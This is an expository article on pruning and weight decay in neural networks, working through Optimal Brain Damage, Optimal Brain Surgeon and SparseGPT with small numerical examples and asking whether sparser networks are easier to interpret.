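# Pruning and weight decay in neural networks, and whether sparser networks are easier to interpret

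## What weights are, and what a simpler network could mean

Pruning deletes weights from a neural network, usually after training. Weight decay steadily pulls every weight towards zero during training. Engineers have used both since the 1980s to make networks smaller and faster, and to stop them from memorising their training data. Some also hoped that a smaller network would be easier for a person to understand. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and they proposed trimming it until a few rules remained. People still disagree about whether trimming does this, partly because they mean different things by a simple network.

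### A network with nine weights

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Each unit (or neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A very small example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it computes the logical function XOR: the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used a network of this shape as a test case. It has nine weights, because each of the three units has two incoming connections and a bias, a constant that the unit adds whatever the input. These values work:

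h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. With one input on, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct.

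In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Suppose the loss is the average squared error over the four possible inputs, and the weight from h₂ to the output is −1 instead of −2. The network would then output 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are on, and the loss would be 1/4. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The slope for this weight is 0.5, so raising the weight would raise the loss. A training step therefore lowers the weight a little, towards −2.

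At −2 all the slopes are zero, so the gradient no longer helps to tell an important weight from an idle one, but curvature still does. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the loss bends as weights move, singly and in pairs. Moving the weight from h₁ to the output by an amount d raises the loss to 1.5d², while moving the weight from h₂ by the same amount raises it only to 0.25d². Deleting the first weight, whose size is 1, therefore raises the loss by 1.5, and deleting the second, whose size is 2, raises it by only 1.0, even though the second weight is larger. The pruning method Optimal Brain Damage is based on combining size with curvature in this way.

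The entries for pairs matter too. Deleting both of those weights gives a loss of only 0.5, less than deleting either alone, because the two errors partly cancel. The resulting network is still not a good one, since it answers 0 to everything. But the table grows with the square of the number of weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla counted 6.5 million entries for a digit-reading network with about 2,600 adjustable numbers.

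### Deleting and shrinking

Le Cun and colleagues define deleting a weight as setting it to zero and freezing it there. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are exactly zero. Two of the XOR network's nine weights, both biases, are zero, so its sparsity is 22%. A network with almost no zeros is dense. Researchers also call activations sparse when they are zero on most inputs, but this is separate from weight sparsity. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parts on each input, yet nearly all its weights are nonzero.

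Deleting a whole unit is coarser than deleting a single weight, since removing h₂ also removes four of the nine weights. Mozer and Smolensky deleted whole units, and defined a unit's relevance as the training error without it minus the training error with it. Deleting scattered single weights can leave every unit in place with fewer connections.

Others at the time added a penalty to the loss so that inessential weights would fade during training. Mozer and Smolensky distrusted this because someone has to balance the penalty against the error, perhaps repeatedly as learning proceeds, and in their experience training often got stuck at a compromise between the two. Le Cun and colleagues saw pruning and decay as more closely related. Repeatedly deleting the smallest weights and retraining, in ever finer steps, becomes in the limit a decay that falls disproportionately on small weights. Ordinary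 weight decay, which penalises squared weights, shrinks large weights the most and usually leaves small ones short of zero, so a network can undergo a good deal of it and still have no weights that are exactly zero.

The main early motive for simplifying networks was to improve generalisation, which is performance on data not seen in training. Le Cun and colleagues trained a network on about 9,300 digits and tested it on about 3,350 others. They argued that, with a fixed amount of data, a network with too many weights generalises badly, while one with too few cannot represent the data.

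### Four senses of "simple"

A simple network most commonly means one with few nonzero weights. Le Cun and colleagues used roughly this measure and admitted that it was inexact. One reason is that a network's size can be counted in more than one way. Their network had about 100,000 connections, but many of them shared a value, so only 2,578 numbers were free to vary.

Weight decay favors small weights instead, but weights can change size without changing what the network does. In the XOR network, multiplying both weights into h₁ by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten leaves the output for every input and the number of zeros unchanged, but raises the sum of the squared weights from 10 to about 207.

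Simplicity can also mean a short description, measured in bits. Le Cun and colleagues suggested that a network that takes few bits to describe is more likely to generalise, because it has presumably kept the essence of the data and dropped the redundancy. The description has to give the position of each nonzero weight as well as its value. Specifying one position among a billion takes about 30 bits if each is listed separately. Widening a network therefore makes its description longer, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

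A simpler network could also mean one whose computation a person can follow, which is the sense that matters to a reader. A network that is simpler in the other senses may not be simpler in this one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Having fewer weights leaves less to read, which helps, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains makes sense.

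### What people try to read

The most familiar kind of explanation is a rule, such as "answer 1 if exactly one input is on" for the XOR network. This rule predicts every output, but it leaves out that h₁ counts the inputs and h₂ detects when both are on. A different network could produce the same outputs using one hidden unit for each of the two "exactly one" cases. A rule can therefore predict a network's behaviour correctly while describing its workings wrongly or not at all.

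Attribution maps have a similar limitation. They mark the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that most influence the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that such a map can highlight the influential region of a picture without showing how the network represents or uses it. Some attribution methods are also insensitive to the network's weights, which makes their maps poor evidence of what the network learned.

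The single neuron is the obvious place to start when looking inside a network. Some neurons stand for one concept, which is convenient, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts (or "features") than they have neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Suppose a network has only one number, h, to record both whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. Let h be 1 for French, −1 for a dog and 0 for neither. The next layer can read off French as ReLU(h) and the dog as ReLU(−h). This fails only for French texts that mention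 a dog, where the 1 and −1 cancel and both features seem absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text in 10,000, and the expected squared error is a fiftieth of what it would be if the network stored one feature and always recorded the other as absent.

Small networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a small network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because Shi and colleagues show that rotating two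 perfectly separate features by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both features, even though the stored features still don't overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the packing. It rewrites the first network's activations as a few active entries from a much longer list and learns to rebuild the original activations from those entries. Researchers then try to name each entry. The rebuilding is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which the language model GPT-4 used activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million entries and predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. They also doubt that sparser always means clearer, since a long enough list could end up with one entry for each piece of data, which would explain nothing.

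A circuit is an account of how parts of a network, such as features or neurons, work together. It consists of nodes and the edges between them, and it should be enough to produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it. Researchers define nodes differently, so the sizes of circuits from different papers are often not comparable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) treats each nonzero weight as an edge, while other papers treat whole layers as nodes.

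The usual test of a circuit is ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with a constant and checking how the output changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the XOR network makes the output wrong only when both inputs are on, which fits the description of h₂ as a detector of that case. Setting h₂ to 0.25, its average over the four input pairs, makes all four outputs wrong, so the conclusion depends on the choice of constant even in a network this small. Gao and colleagues use averages, first ablating everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient, then ablating the circuit itself to test whether it is necessary.

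### Two opposed expectations

Pruning could make a network easier or harder to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) set out the case for each, and allowed for the possibility that pruning makes no difference until accuracy suffers. One argument is that superfluous weights obscure a simpler function, so deleting them exposes the parts that compute it. The opposing argument is that a large network has room to represent many human concepts separately, and removing weights forces it to compress those concepts until they are no longer distinct.

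Superposition is one reason to doubt that smaller networks are easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks are noisy simulations of much larger, very sparse ones. If they are right, the larger network is the readable one, and shrinking a network should make it harder to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dense layer of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. Evidently a layer's function can be kept more or less intact with an eighth as many neurons, but on the superposition account the narrow copy should be harder to read.

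But that squeeze comes from a shortage of neurons, which deleting single weights need not cause. Frankle and Bau note that a network pruned weight by weight keeps all its neurons, and so could hold just as many readable ones. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) concludes from the same theory that features interfere with each other less when a fixed number of weights is spread over more neurons. Relatedly, Gao and colleagues train networks with most weights held at zero because a neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many places. The pessimistic view is therefore strongest when pruning removes whole neurons.

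Pruning a network after training may not make it easier to interpret, because the dense network's features may already overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight in such a network can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A pruning method that keeps the weights the loss depends on most may well keep the ones that take part in the most circuits.

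## Optimal Brain Damage: ranking weights by curvature

Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) ranks weights by saliency, which Le Cun and colleagues defined as the change in training loss that deleting a weight would cause. Measuring saliencies directly takes too long, because each weight has to be deleted in turn and the loss measured again. For the 2,578 free weights in their digit-reading network, one round of measurements would have taken 2,578 passes through the training data, and the saliencies would have changed once some weights were removed. OBD instead estimates all the saliencies together from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

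### Three approximations

Call the loss E and the weights u₁, u₂ and so on. If each weight uᵢ moves by an amount δuᵢ, a Taylor series gives the change in the loss:

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (over pairs with i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. The diagonal Hessian entry hᵢᵢ is the curvature along that weight alone, and the off-diagonal entries hᵢⱼ measure the interaction between weights i and j. The higher-order terms multiply three or more weight changes together. OBD keeps only the second sum and drops each of the others with a separate approximation.

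The extremal approximation drops the slopes by assuming that training has converged to a local minimum, where every slope is zero. No curvature is negative at a minimum, so under this assumption deleting a weight cannot lower the loss. In practice, people often stop training early. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, trained many of their networks only until the error was small enough, and they point out that the slopes are then not all zero and the curvature may not be positive.

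OBD can rank weights wrongly when training stops before the slope of the loss reaches zero. Suppose the loss is 2x₁² + ½x₂², an example from the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), and training stops at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.3, just before reaching the minimum at zero. The curvatures are 4 and 1, so OBD's curvature term predicts that deleting x₁ will raise the loss by 0.02 and deleting x₂ will raise it by 0.045. OBD would therefore delete x₁. (The survey's claim that it would delete x₂ does not follow from the formula.) But both deletions lower the loss, from 0.065 to 0.045 for x₁ and to 0.02 for x₂, so OBD picks the worse one. Including the slopes gives the right answer here and adds little computation, since training computes them anyway. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) restores the slope in this way, and *The LLM Surgeon*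 (2023) adds a similar correction for language models.

The diagonal approximation drops the terms for pairs of weights. This adds no error when only one weight is deleted and the rest stay fixed, because every pair then includes a weight that has not changed. When several weights are deleted at once, the approximation treats their joint effect as the sum of their separate effects. For the two weights into the output of the XOR network, that sum is 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.5. The sum can also be too low. If two equal weights carry the same input to an output, deleting both raises the squared error four times as much as deleting one, while the sum predicts only twice as much. Hassibi and Stork designed their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, to account for these pairs.

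The quadratic approximation drops the remaining, higher-order terms, so it assumes that the loss follows a parabola from the weight's present value all the way to zero. A Taylor series is reliable only for small changes, and Reed and Marks object that deleting a weight is not necessarily a small one. For example, a unit with an input of 1 and a weight u of 3 outputs tanh(u), or 0.995. The tanh function is almost flat at 3, so small changes to the weight barely alter the output, and the curvature of the squared error is tiny. The approximation therefore predicts that deleting the weight will raise the error by only about 0.0009. Deletion actually reduces the output to 0 and raises the error by 0.99, over a thousand times more than predicted.

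Deleting weights in small batches limits the total movement, but each deleted weight still has to move from its current value to zero. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured curvature at several points along that path and added up the results. On small image classifiers, the most elaborate versions often did hardly any better than those that needed less computation. So the parabola can fail badly, as it does for the tanh unit, but such examples don't show that it usually does.

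With all three approximations in place, only ½ Σ hₖₖ δuₖ² is left. Deleting weight k means moving it by −uₖ, so its saliency is

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

### Where it disagrees with magnitude pruning

Suppose one weight is 2.0 with a curvature of 0.1, and another is 0.5 with a curvature of 4. Their saliencies are 0.1 × 2.0² / 2 = 0.2 and 4 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.5. Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight because it is smaller. OBD deletes the first, because the loss is so flat in that direction that moving the weight from 2 to 0 raises the loss less than deleting the second would. Because the first weight is four times as large and the formula squares the weight, the second needs more than sixteen times the curvature to have the higher saliency, and it has forty times.

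Magnitude pruning ranks weights in the same order as OBD if every weight has the same curvature. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* warns that this is a strong assumption.

The tenfold rescaling of the weights around h₁ in the XOR network shows why curvature matters. Such a change can reverse the ranking of weights by magnitude, but it leaves their saliencies the same. The weight out of h₁ is a tenth of its old size, but its input from h₁ is ten times as large, so its curvature is a hundred times greater. Saliency is proportional to the curvature times the square of the weight, so the two changes cancel.

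Curvature alone would also be a poor guide, because deleting a weight that is already almost zero does little even if its curvature is high. Berman and colleagues compared ways of ranking weights on two small networks, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They measured curvature with the Fisher information, which is closely related to the Hessian. Ranking by curvature alone did worse than ranking by magnitude in three of the four cases. Measures that combined curvature and magnitude did better than either alone in all four cases. The simplest of these multiplies the weight's size by the square root of its curvature, which gives the same order as OBD's saliency would with the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

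### Getting the curvatures in one backward pass

The formula needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, which has one curvature per weight, and computing the whole matrix to get it would be too slow. Backpropagation makes training practical by finding the slopes from the output backwards, so that each layer reuses the results from the layer above it. OBD finds the curvatures in the same way, using a version for second derivatives that Le Cun had worked out in his 1987 doctoral thesis.

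Write aᵢ for the weighted sum entering unit i, f for the function the unit applies to it, and zᵢ = f(aᵢ) for the result. With squared error and a target dᵢ, the curvature at an output unit is

∂²E/∂aᵢ² = 2f′(aᵢ)² − 2(dᵢ − zᵢ) f″(aᵢ)

For a unit further back, the calculation combines the curvatures of the units l that it feeds:

∂²E/∂aᵢ² = f′(aᵢ)² Σₗ wₗᵢ² ∂²E/∂aₗ² + f″(aᵢ) ∂E/∂zᵢ

The curvature for the weight from unit j to unit i is then

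∂²E/∂wᵢⱼ² = zⱼ² ∂²E/∂aᵢ²

These formulas apply to one training example, and the final figure is an average over all of them.

The XOR network is a convenient way to check these estimates. Its output unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so the curvature there is 2 for every input. Over the four inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, whose squares average 1.5. The weight from h₁ to the output therefore has a curvature of 3 and a saliency of 1.5, which is exactly how much the error rises when that weight is deleted. One layer back, the weight from x₁ to h₁ has a curvature of 2 when x₁ is on and 0 when it is off. Its average curvature is 1, so its saliency is 0.5, which also equals the actual rise in error.

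All this takes about as much work as computing a gradient, but only because the second formula omits the second derivatives for pairs of units within a layer. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula, which includes them and makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the layer's width. OBD therefore ignores pairs both when it computes saliencies and when it adds them up, and even its diagonal is an estimate. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) notes that this estimate is biased unless the omitted entries are zero.

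The bias can be large. Suppose x₁ in the XOR network were the output of a lower unit, and both inputs were on. Raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, so the output, h₁ − 2h₂, falls by the same amount, and the true curvature is 2. The shortcut adds the contributions through h₁ and h₂ as if they were unrelated and gets 2 + 8 = 10. Elsayed and colleagues removed much of the error in their tests by using exact curvatures at the output layer, which take little compute for common losses, and keeping the shortcut for the rest. On small digit classifiers, this came closer to the true diagonal than any of the other approximations they tried.

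Optimal Brain Damage needs one more step for shared weights. In the digit network, a first-layer unit looks at a five-by-five-pixel patch of the image, and 576 units apply the same 26 numbers to different patches. One free weight can therefore control hundreds of connections, and deleting it removes them all. Le Cun and colleagues calculate its curvature by adding up the curvatures of those connections. The exact curvature would also include terms for pairs of connections, since they all change together, but Le Cun and colleagues omit these terms.

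The terms containing f″ can make a weight's curvature negative. Its saliency is then negative too, meaning that deleting the weight is predicted to improve the fit. Le Cun and colleagues mention that these terms can sometimes be left out, a step known as the Levenberg-Marquardt approximation. The remaining terms are made of squares, so the curvature can't be negative. According to Laurent and colleagues, this is the version people use in practice. Leaving out the f″ terms loses nothing in ReLU networks, because a ReLU is made of two straight lines and f″ is zero everywhere except at the corner.

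### The recipe

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the curvature hₖₖ for each free weight.
4. Compute each saliency, hₖₖuₖ²/2.
5. Sort the weights by saliency and delete some of those at the bottom.
6. Go back to step 2.

The user chooses how many weights to delete in step 5. The loop matters because deleting weights moves the network away from its minimum, which undermines the extremal approximation, and retraining brings the network back to a minimum. The curvatures are then recomputed, since the old ones were calculated before the weights changed. Le Cun and colleagues also suggest gentler variants, such as shrinking low-saliency weights instead of zeroing them, or letting deleted weights grow back.

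### The digit experiments

The test case was a working system for reading zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) describe using 9,298 handwritten digits from mail passing through the Buffalo post office and 3,349 printed digits. They trained the network on 9,840 digits from both groups and tested it on the other 2,707. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives the training and test set sizes as about 9,300 and 3,350, probably by mistake, since these figures closely match the handwritten and printed totals.

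Le Cun and colleagues first used OBD as a design aid. They charted the saliencies in an earlier network with 10,000 free weights and were surprised to find that several large groups of weights were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only by 50% on the test set, so much of what the layer had learned was apparently specific to the training examples. Despite the higher squared error, the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits.

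Squared error and classification error can move in opposite directions, as they did here, because they measure different things. In the later digit network, the target was +1 for the correct digit's output and −1 for the other nine. Outputs of 0.2 for the correct digit and −0.3 for the rest are far from those targets but still give the right classification. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task. This also limits OBD, because saliency estimates how much deleting a weight would increase the chosen loss, and a weight can affect that loss while having little effect on the result the user wants.

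Further changes of this kind reduced the network to 2,578 free weights, about a quarter of the original number. OBD then deleted weights automatically from this already reduced network. Deleting by saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting by magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph.

Le Cun and colleagues also compared the actual rise in loss with the predicted rise, which is the sum of the deleted weights' saliencies. The two matched well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to the neglected interactions between pairs of weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the neglected higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

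With retraining, performance on both the training and test sets stayed almost the same until about 1,500 weights had been removed, leaving fewer than 1,100. The network could lose nearly twice as many weights as the formula could account for because the remaining weights adjusted, so the ranking explains only part of the final result.

### How well saliency predicts damage

Ten years later, Reed and Marks repeated the check weight by weight. They took a small network with ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, deleted individual weights and plotted the rise in error against the saliency. In the freshly trained network, small saliencies predicted the damage reasonably well. The predictions were worse after they pruned part of the network, even though they retrained it and computed new saliencies. Deleting some weights with small saliencies then raised the error much more than deleting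 others with larger ones. This may be because a network with more weights than it needs has many nearly flat directions, where a parabola approximates the error well enough, and pruning removes these first.

Laurent and colleagues tested larger networks at much higher sparsity. They deleted weights over 140 rounds without retraining between rounds, deliberately violating OBD's extremal approximation. They tested the saliency with and without the slope. The table gives the change in training loss, averaged over five runs.

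| Network and data | Sparsity | Magnitude | OBD | OBD with slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.85% | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.22 |

OBD has the lower average in every row, although in the last row its lead over magnitude pruning is smaller than the variation between runs. Restoring the slope helped a lot in two of the three networks. Using the slope alone did nearly as well as using the slope and curvature together.

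But most of these differences disappeared when Laurent and colleagues retrained the networks. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, a single pass through the training data removed the advantage. How well a network kept its loss just after pruning was only weakly correlated with its final error, with a rank correlation of 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The correlation was 0.67 for the MNIST network. Saliency estimates the damage before the other weights adjust, so a better estimate is less useful if retraining repairs most of that damage.

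The formula has nevertheless come back into use for language models, with an approximation of curvature that takes less computation. When a network outputs probabilities that fit the data well, the curvature along a weight is roughly the average of its squared slopes on individual examples. At a minimum, the positive and negative slopes cancel out, but their squares are all added together, so their average isn't zero. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared slopes. *Fishers for Free* (2025) reports that pruning VGG-13, an image network, with Adam's averages worked slightly less well than pruning with a properly computed Fisher information and much better than pruning at random.

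Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used Adam's averages in the OBD formula to prune OPT-125M, a language model with about 125 million weights, gradually during training. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 90% sparsity, ranking all the weights in a single list gave a perplexity of 43.8 with saliency and 54.8 with magnitude. Typical weight sizes differ between parts of the model, so ranking by magnitude in a single list removed almost all the weights from some parts and left others fairly dense. Saliencies all estimate a rise in the loss, so it is reasonable to compare them across layers. When Jang and colleagues ranked weights within each layer instead, magnitude improved to 47.6 and the gap narrowed to about three points. Much of the advantage of curvature in this experiment therefore came from deciding how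 many weights to remove from each layer.

### Size, speed and generalisation

In the abstract of *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun and colleagues promise better generalisation, fewer required training examples, and faster learning or classification. They report in the conclusion that the digit network became significantly faster and slightly more accurate. They never claim that pruning made the network easier to understand, which Mozer and Smolensky had hoped to achieve by deleting units. They describe OBD as a tool for "network design and analysis", but the analysis consisted of finding out which groups of weights the network could do without.

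The formula also doesn't favour a readable network. A saliency condenses a weight's effect on every training example into one number, and weights with different jobs can share the same number. In the XOR network, deleting either the weight from x₁ to h₂ or the weight from h₂ to the output raises the loss by 1.0. The first weight helps to detect that both inputs are on, and the second uses that detection to cancel the output, but their saliencies don't show this difference.

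## Optimal Brain Surgeon and the pruning of large language models

Optimal Brain Damage estimates how much the loss would rise if one weight were set to zero and the others stayed unchanged. This estimate is too high when adjusting other weights could partly compensate for the deletion. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), which calculates the best adjustment to the remaining weights for each possible deletion and ranks weights by how much the loss would still rise after that adjustment. OBS needs far too much memory for a large network, but versions that treat each layer separately have become a common way to prune language models.

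### Deleting one weight and adjusting the rest

OBS still assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is a parabola around it, but it keeps the terms for pairs of weights that OBD drops. Write wₖ for weight k, δw for the list of changes to all the weights, and H for the full Hessian. The rise in loss is then

δE = ½ δwᵀ H δw

This is a compact way of writing the two second-order sums in the Taylor series. Deleting weight k fixes one of the changes, because δwₖ must equal −wₖ, and leaves the others free. OBS looks for the free changes that make δE as small as possible. To enforce the fixed one, Hassibi and Stork add a term that is zero whenever the condition holds, multiplied by an unknown number λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

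L = ½ δwᵀ H δw + λ(δwₖ + wₖ)

At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to every change is zero, so Hδw = −λeₖ, where eₖ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. Multiplying both sides by the inverse Hessian gives δw = −λH⁻¹eₖ. Entry k of this list has to be −wₖ, so λ must be wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ. The best changes are therefore

δw = −(wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ

and putting them back into the formula for δE gives the saliency

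sₖ = wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is 1/hₖₖ, the other weights don't move, and the saliency is the same as OBD's. Otherwise, 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the curvature that remains along weight k after the other weights have moved to compensate. This is never more than hₖₖ, so OBS never predicts more damage than OBD.

The earlier example had one weight of 2.0 with a curvature of 0.1 and another of 0.5 with a curvature of 4. Suppose the off-diagonal entry between them is 0.5. The Hessian then has rows (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 4), and its inverse has rows (26.67, −3.33) and (−3.33, 0.67). Deleting both weights raises the loss by ½(0.1 × 2² + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5²) = 1.2, whereas OBD's two saliencies add up to only 0.7. Deleting just the first weight raises the loss by 0.2 if the second is unchanged. OBS raises the second from 0.5 to 0.75, which reduces the increase in loss to 2²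 / (2 × 26.67) = 0.075.

Deleting the second weight would now raise the loss by another 4 × 0.75² / 2 = 1.125, more than twice its original saliency, because that weight also compensates for the removal of the first. This compensation keeps the loss lower, but it does not obviously help a person work out what each surviving weight is for.

With two weights, OBD and OBS always delete the same one, because the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian scales both saliencies by the same factor (0.375 in this example). With three, they can delete different ones. Suppose three weights all equal 1. The first two carry nearly the same signal, so each has a curvature of 1 and their off-diagonal entry is 0.9. The third has a curvature of 0.5 and doesn't interact with the others. OBD's saliencies are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so it deletes the third weight. OBS's are 0.095, 0.095 and 0.25, so it deletes one of the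 first two and raises the other to 1.9.

### The XOR test

Hassibi and Stork trained an XOR network with nine weights until its error was zero, then used each method to delete one weight. Magnitude pruning deleted the output unit's bias, OBD deleted the connection from the second input to the second hidden unit, and OBS deleted the second hidden unit's bias. Only the network pruned with OBS could still compute XOR. The adjustment OBS calculated for the remaining weights brought its error back to zero without retraining, whereas gradient descent could not retrain the other two networks to zero error.

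When Hassibi and Stork started training from other random weights, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes made a workable choice, but only OBS did so every time. This was because many of the Hessian's off-diagonal entries were about as large as the diagonal ones, as they were in every problem Hassibi and Stork tried.

"Optimal Brain Surgeon" concludes that it is "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair many wrong deletions. Its XOR example is weak evidence for this, because a nine-weight network has almost no weights to spare and one wrong deletion can ruin it. The paper also includes larger examples, such as the MONK's logic problems and the pronunciation network NETtalk. But in Laurent and colleagues' image classifiers, which had many more weights to spare, better saliencies made little difference after retraining.

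### Computing the inverse

OBS needs the inverse of the Hessian, and inverting a large matrix directly is slow. Hassibi and Stork avoid this by building the inverse up one training example at a time. For a network with one output, let x be the list of slopes of that output with respect to each weight on one example. They drop the part of the Hessian that depends on the remaining errors, which leaves the average of xxᵀ over the P training examples. Each example then changes the inverse by a simple correction:

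H⁻¹ₘ₊₁ = H⁻¹ₘ − (H⁻¹ₘ x xᵀ H⁻¹ₘ) / (P + xᵀ H⁻¹ₘ x)

Here m is the number of examples used so far, and x belongs to the next one. The calculation starts from a Hessian with a number α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, in every diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, because a matrix of zeros has no inverse. α also acts as a small penalty on large weight changes, which helps keep the weights in the region where the parabola is a good approximation.

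Dropping the error terms is easy to justify just after training, when the errors are small, but harder to justify after many deletions. Hassibi and Stork argue that it's still right to drop them at that stage. Pruning is supposed to remove what the network learned from noise in the training data, and they think including the errors would put the noise back.

For n weights and P training examples, OBS computes the inverse Hessian in one pass through the data, which takes time proportional to Pn², and repeats this after every deletion. That was manageable for networks with a few thousand weights. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the inverse Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill roughly 100 million terabytes at two bytes per entry.

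### One layer at a time

Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, made OBS practical for bigger networks by changing what it tries to protect. They prune each layer separately and try to keep its outputs the same, without looking at the training loss. If W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row for each output, and X holds the layer's inputs on a small sample of data (the calibration data), they look for a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimises

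‖WX − ŴX‖²

This squared error is exactly quadratic in the weights and is zero before pruning starts, so the OBS formulas are exact for any single deletion in this problem. Removing many weights one by one is still greedy and may miss the best combination.

Each weight also affects only its own row's output, so weights in different rows don't interact, and every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. Apart from a constant factor, this is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which holds the average product of every pair of inputs. For a linear unit, the slopes x in Hassibi and Stork's formula are its inputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a Hessian for all the weights would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, but the shared one has only 16.8 million.

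After each deletion, the method needs the inverse of the Hessian for the weights that remain. Frantar and colleagues compute it from the old inverse with one step of Gaussian elimination. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight changes the other weight's entry in the inverse from 0.667 to 0.667 − 3.33²/26.67 = 0.25, which is 1 divided by that weight's curvature of 4. This shortcut let them prune ResNet50, a medium-sized image classifier, in a little over an hour on one consumer graphics card.

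A layer's output error is only a proxy for the loss. It weights all changes to the outputs equally, whether or not later layers are sensitive to them. Matching the dense layer's outputs also preserves any superposition in them.

### SparseGPT

Optimal Brain Compression is still too slow for the largest language models, because each row ends up with its own pattern of deletions and so needs its own series of inverses. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found a way for all the rows to share one series.

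SparseGPT works through the columns of the matrix from left to right. In each row, it either deletes the weight in the current column and adjusts the weights to its right, or freezes that weight at its current value. The weights that can still change are therefore in the same columns in every row, so all rows can use the same inverse. This cuts the running time by a factor of about the layer's width, or roughly 4,000 for the layer above. Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with about 175 billion weights in around four hours on a single GPU.

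SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete from 128 columns at a time, rather than deleting the same share of every column, so it can delete fewer from the columns that multiply unusually important inputs.

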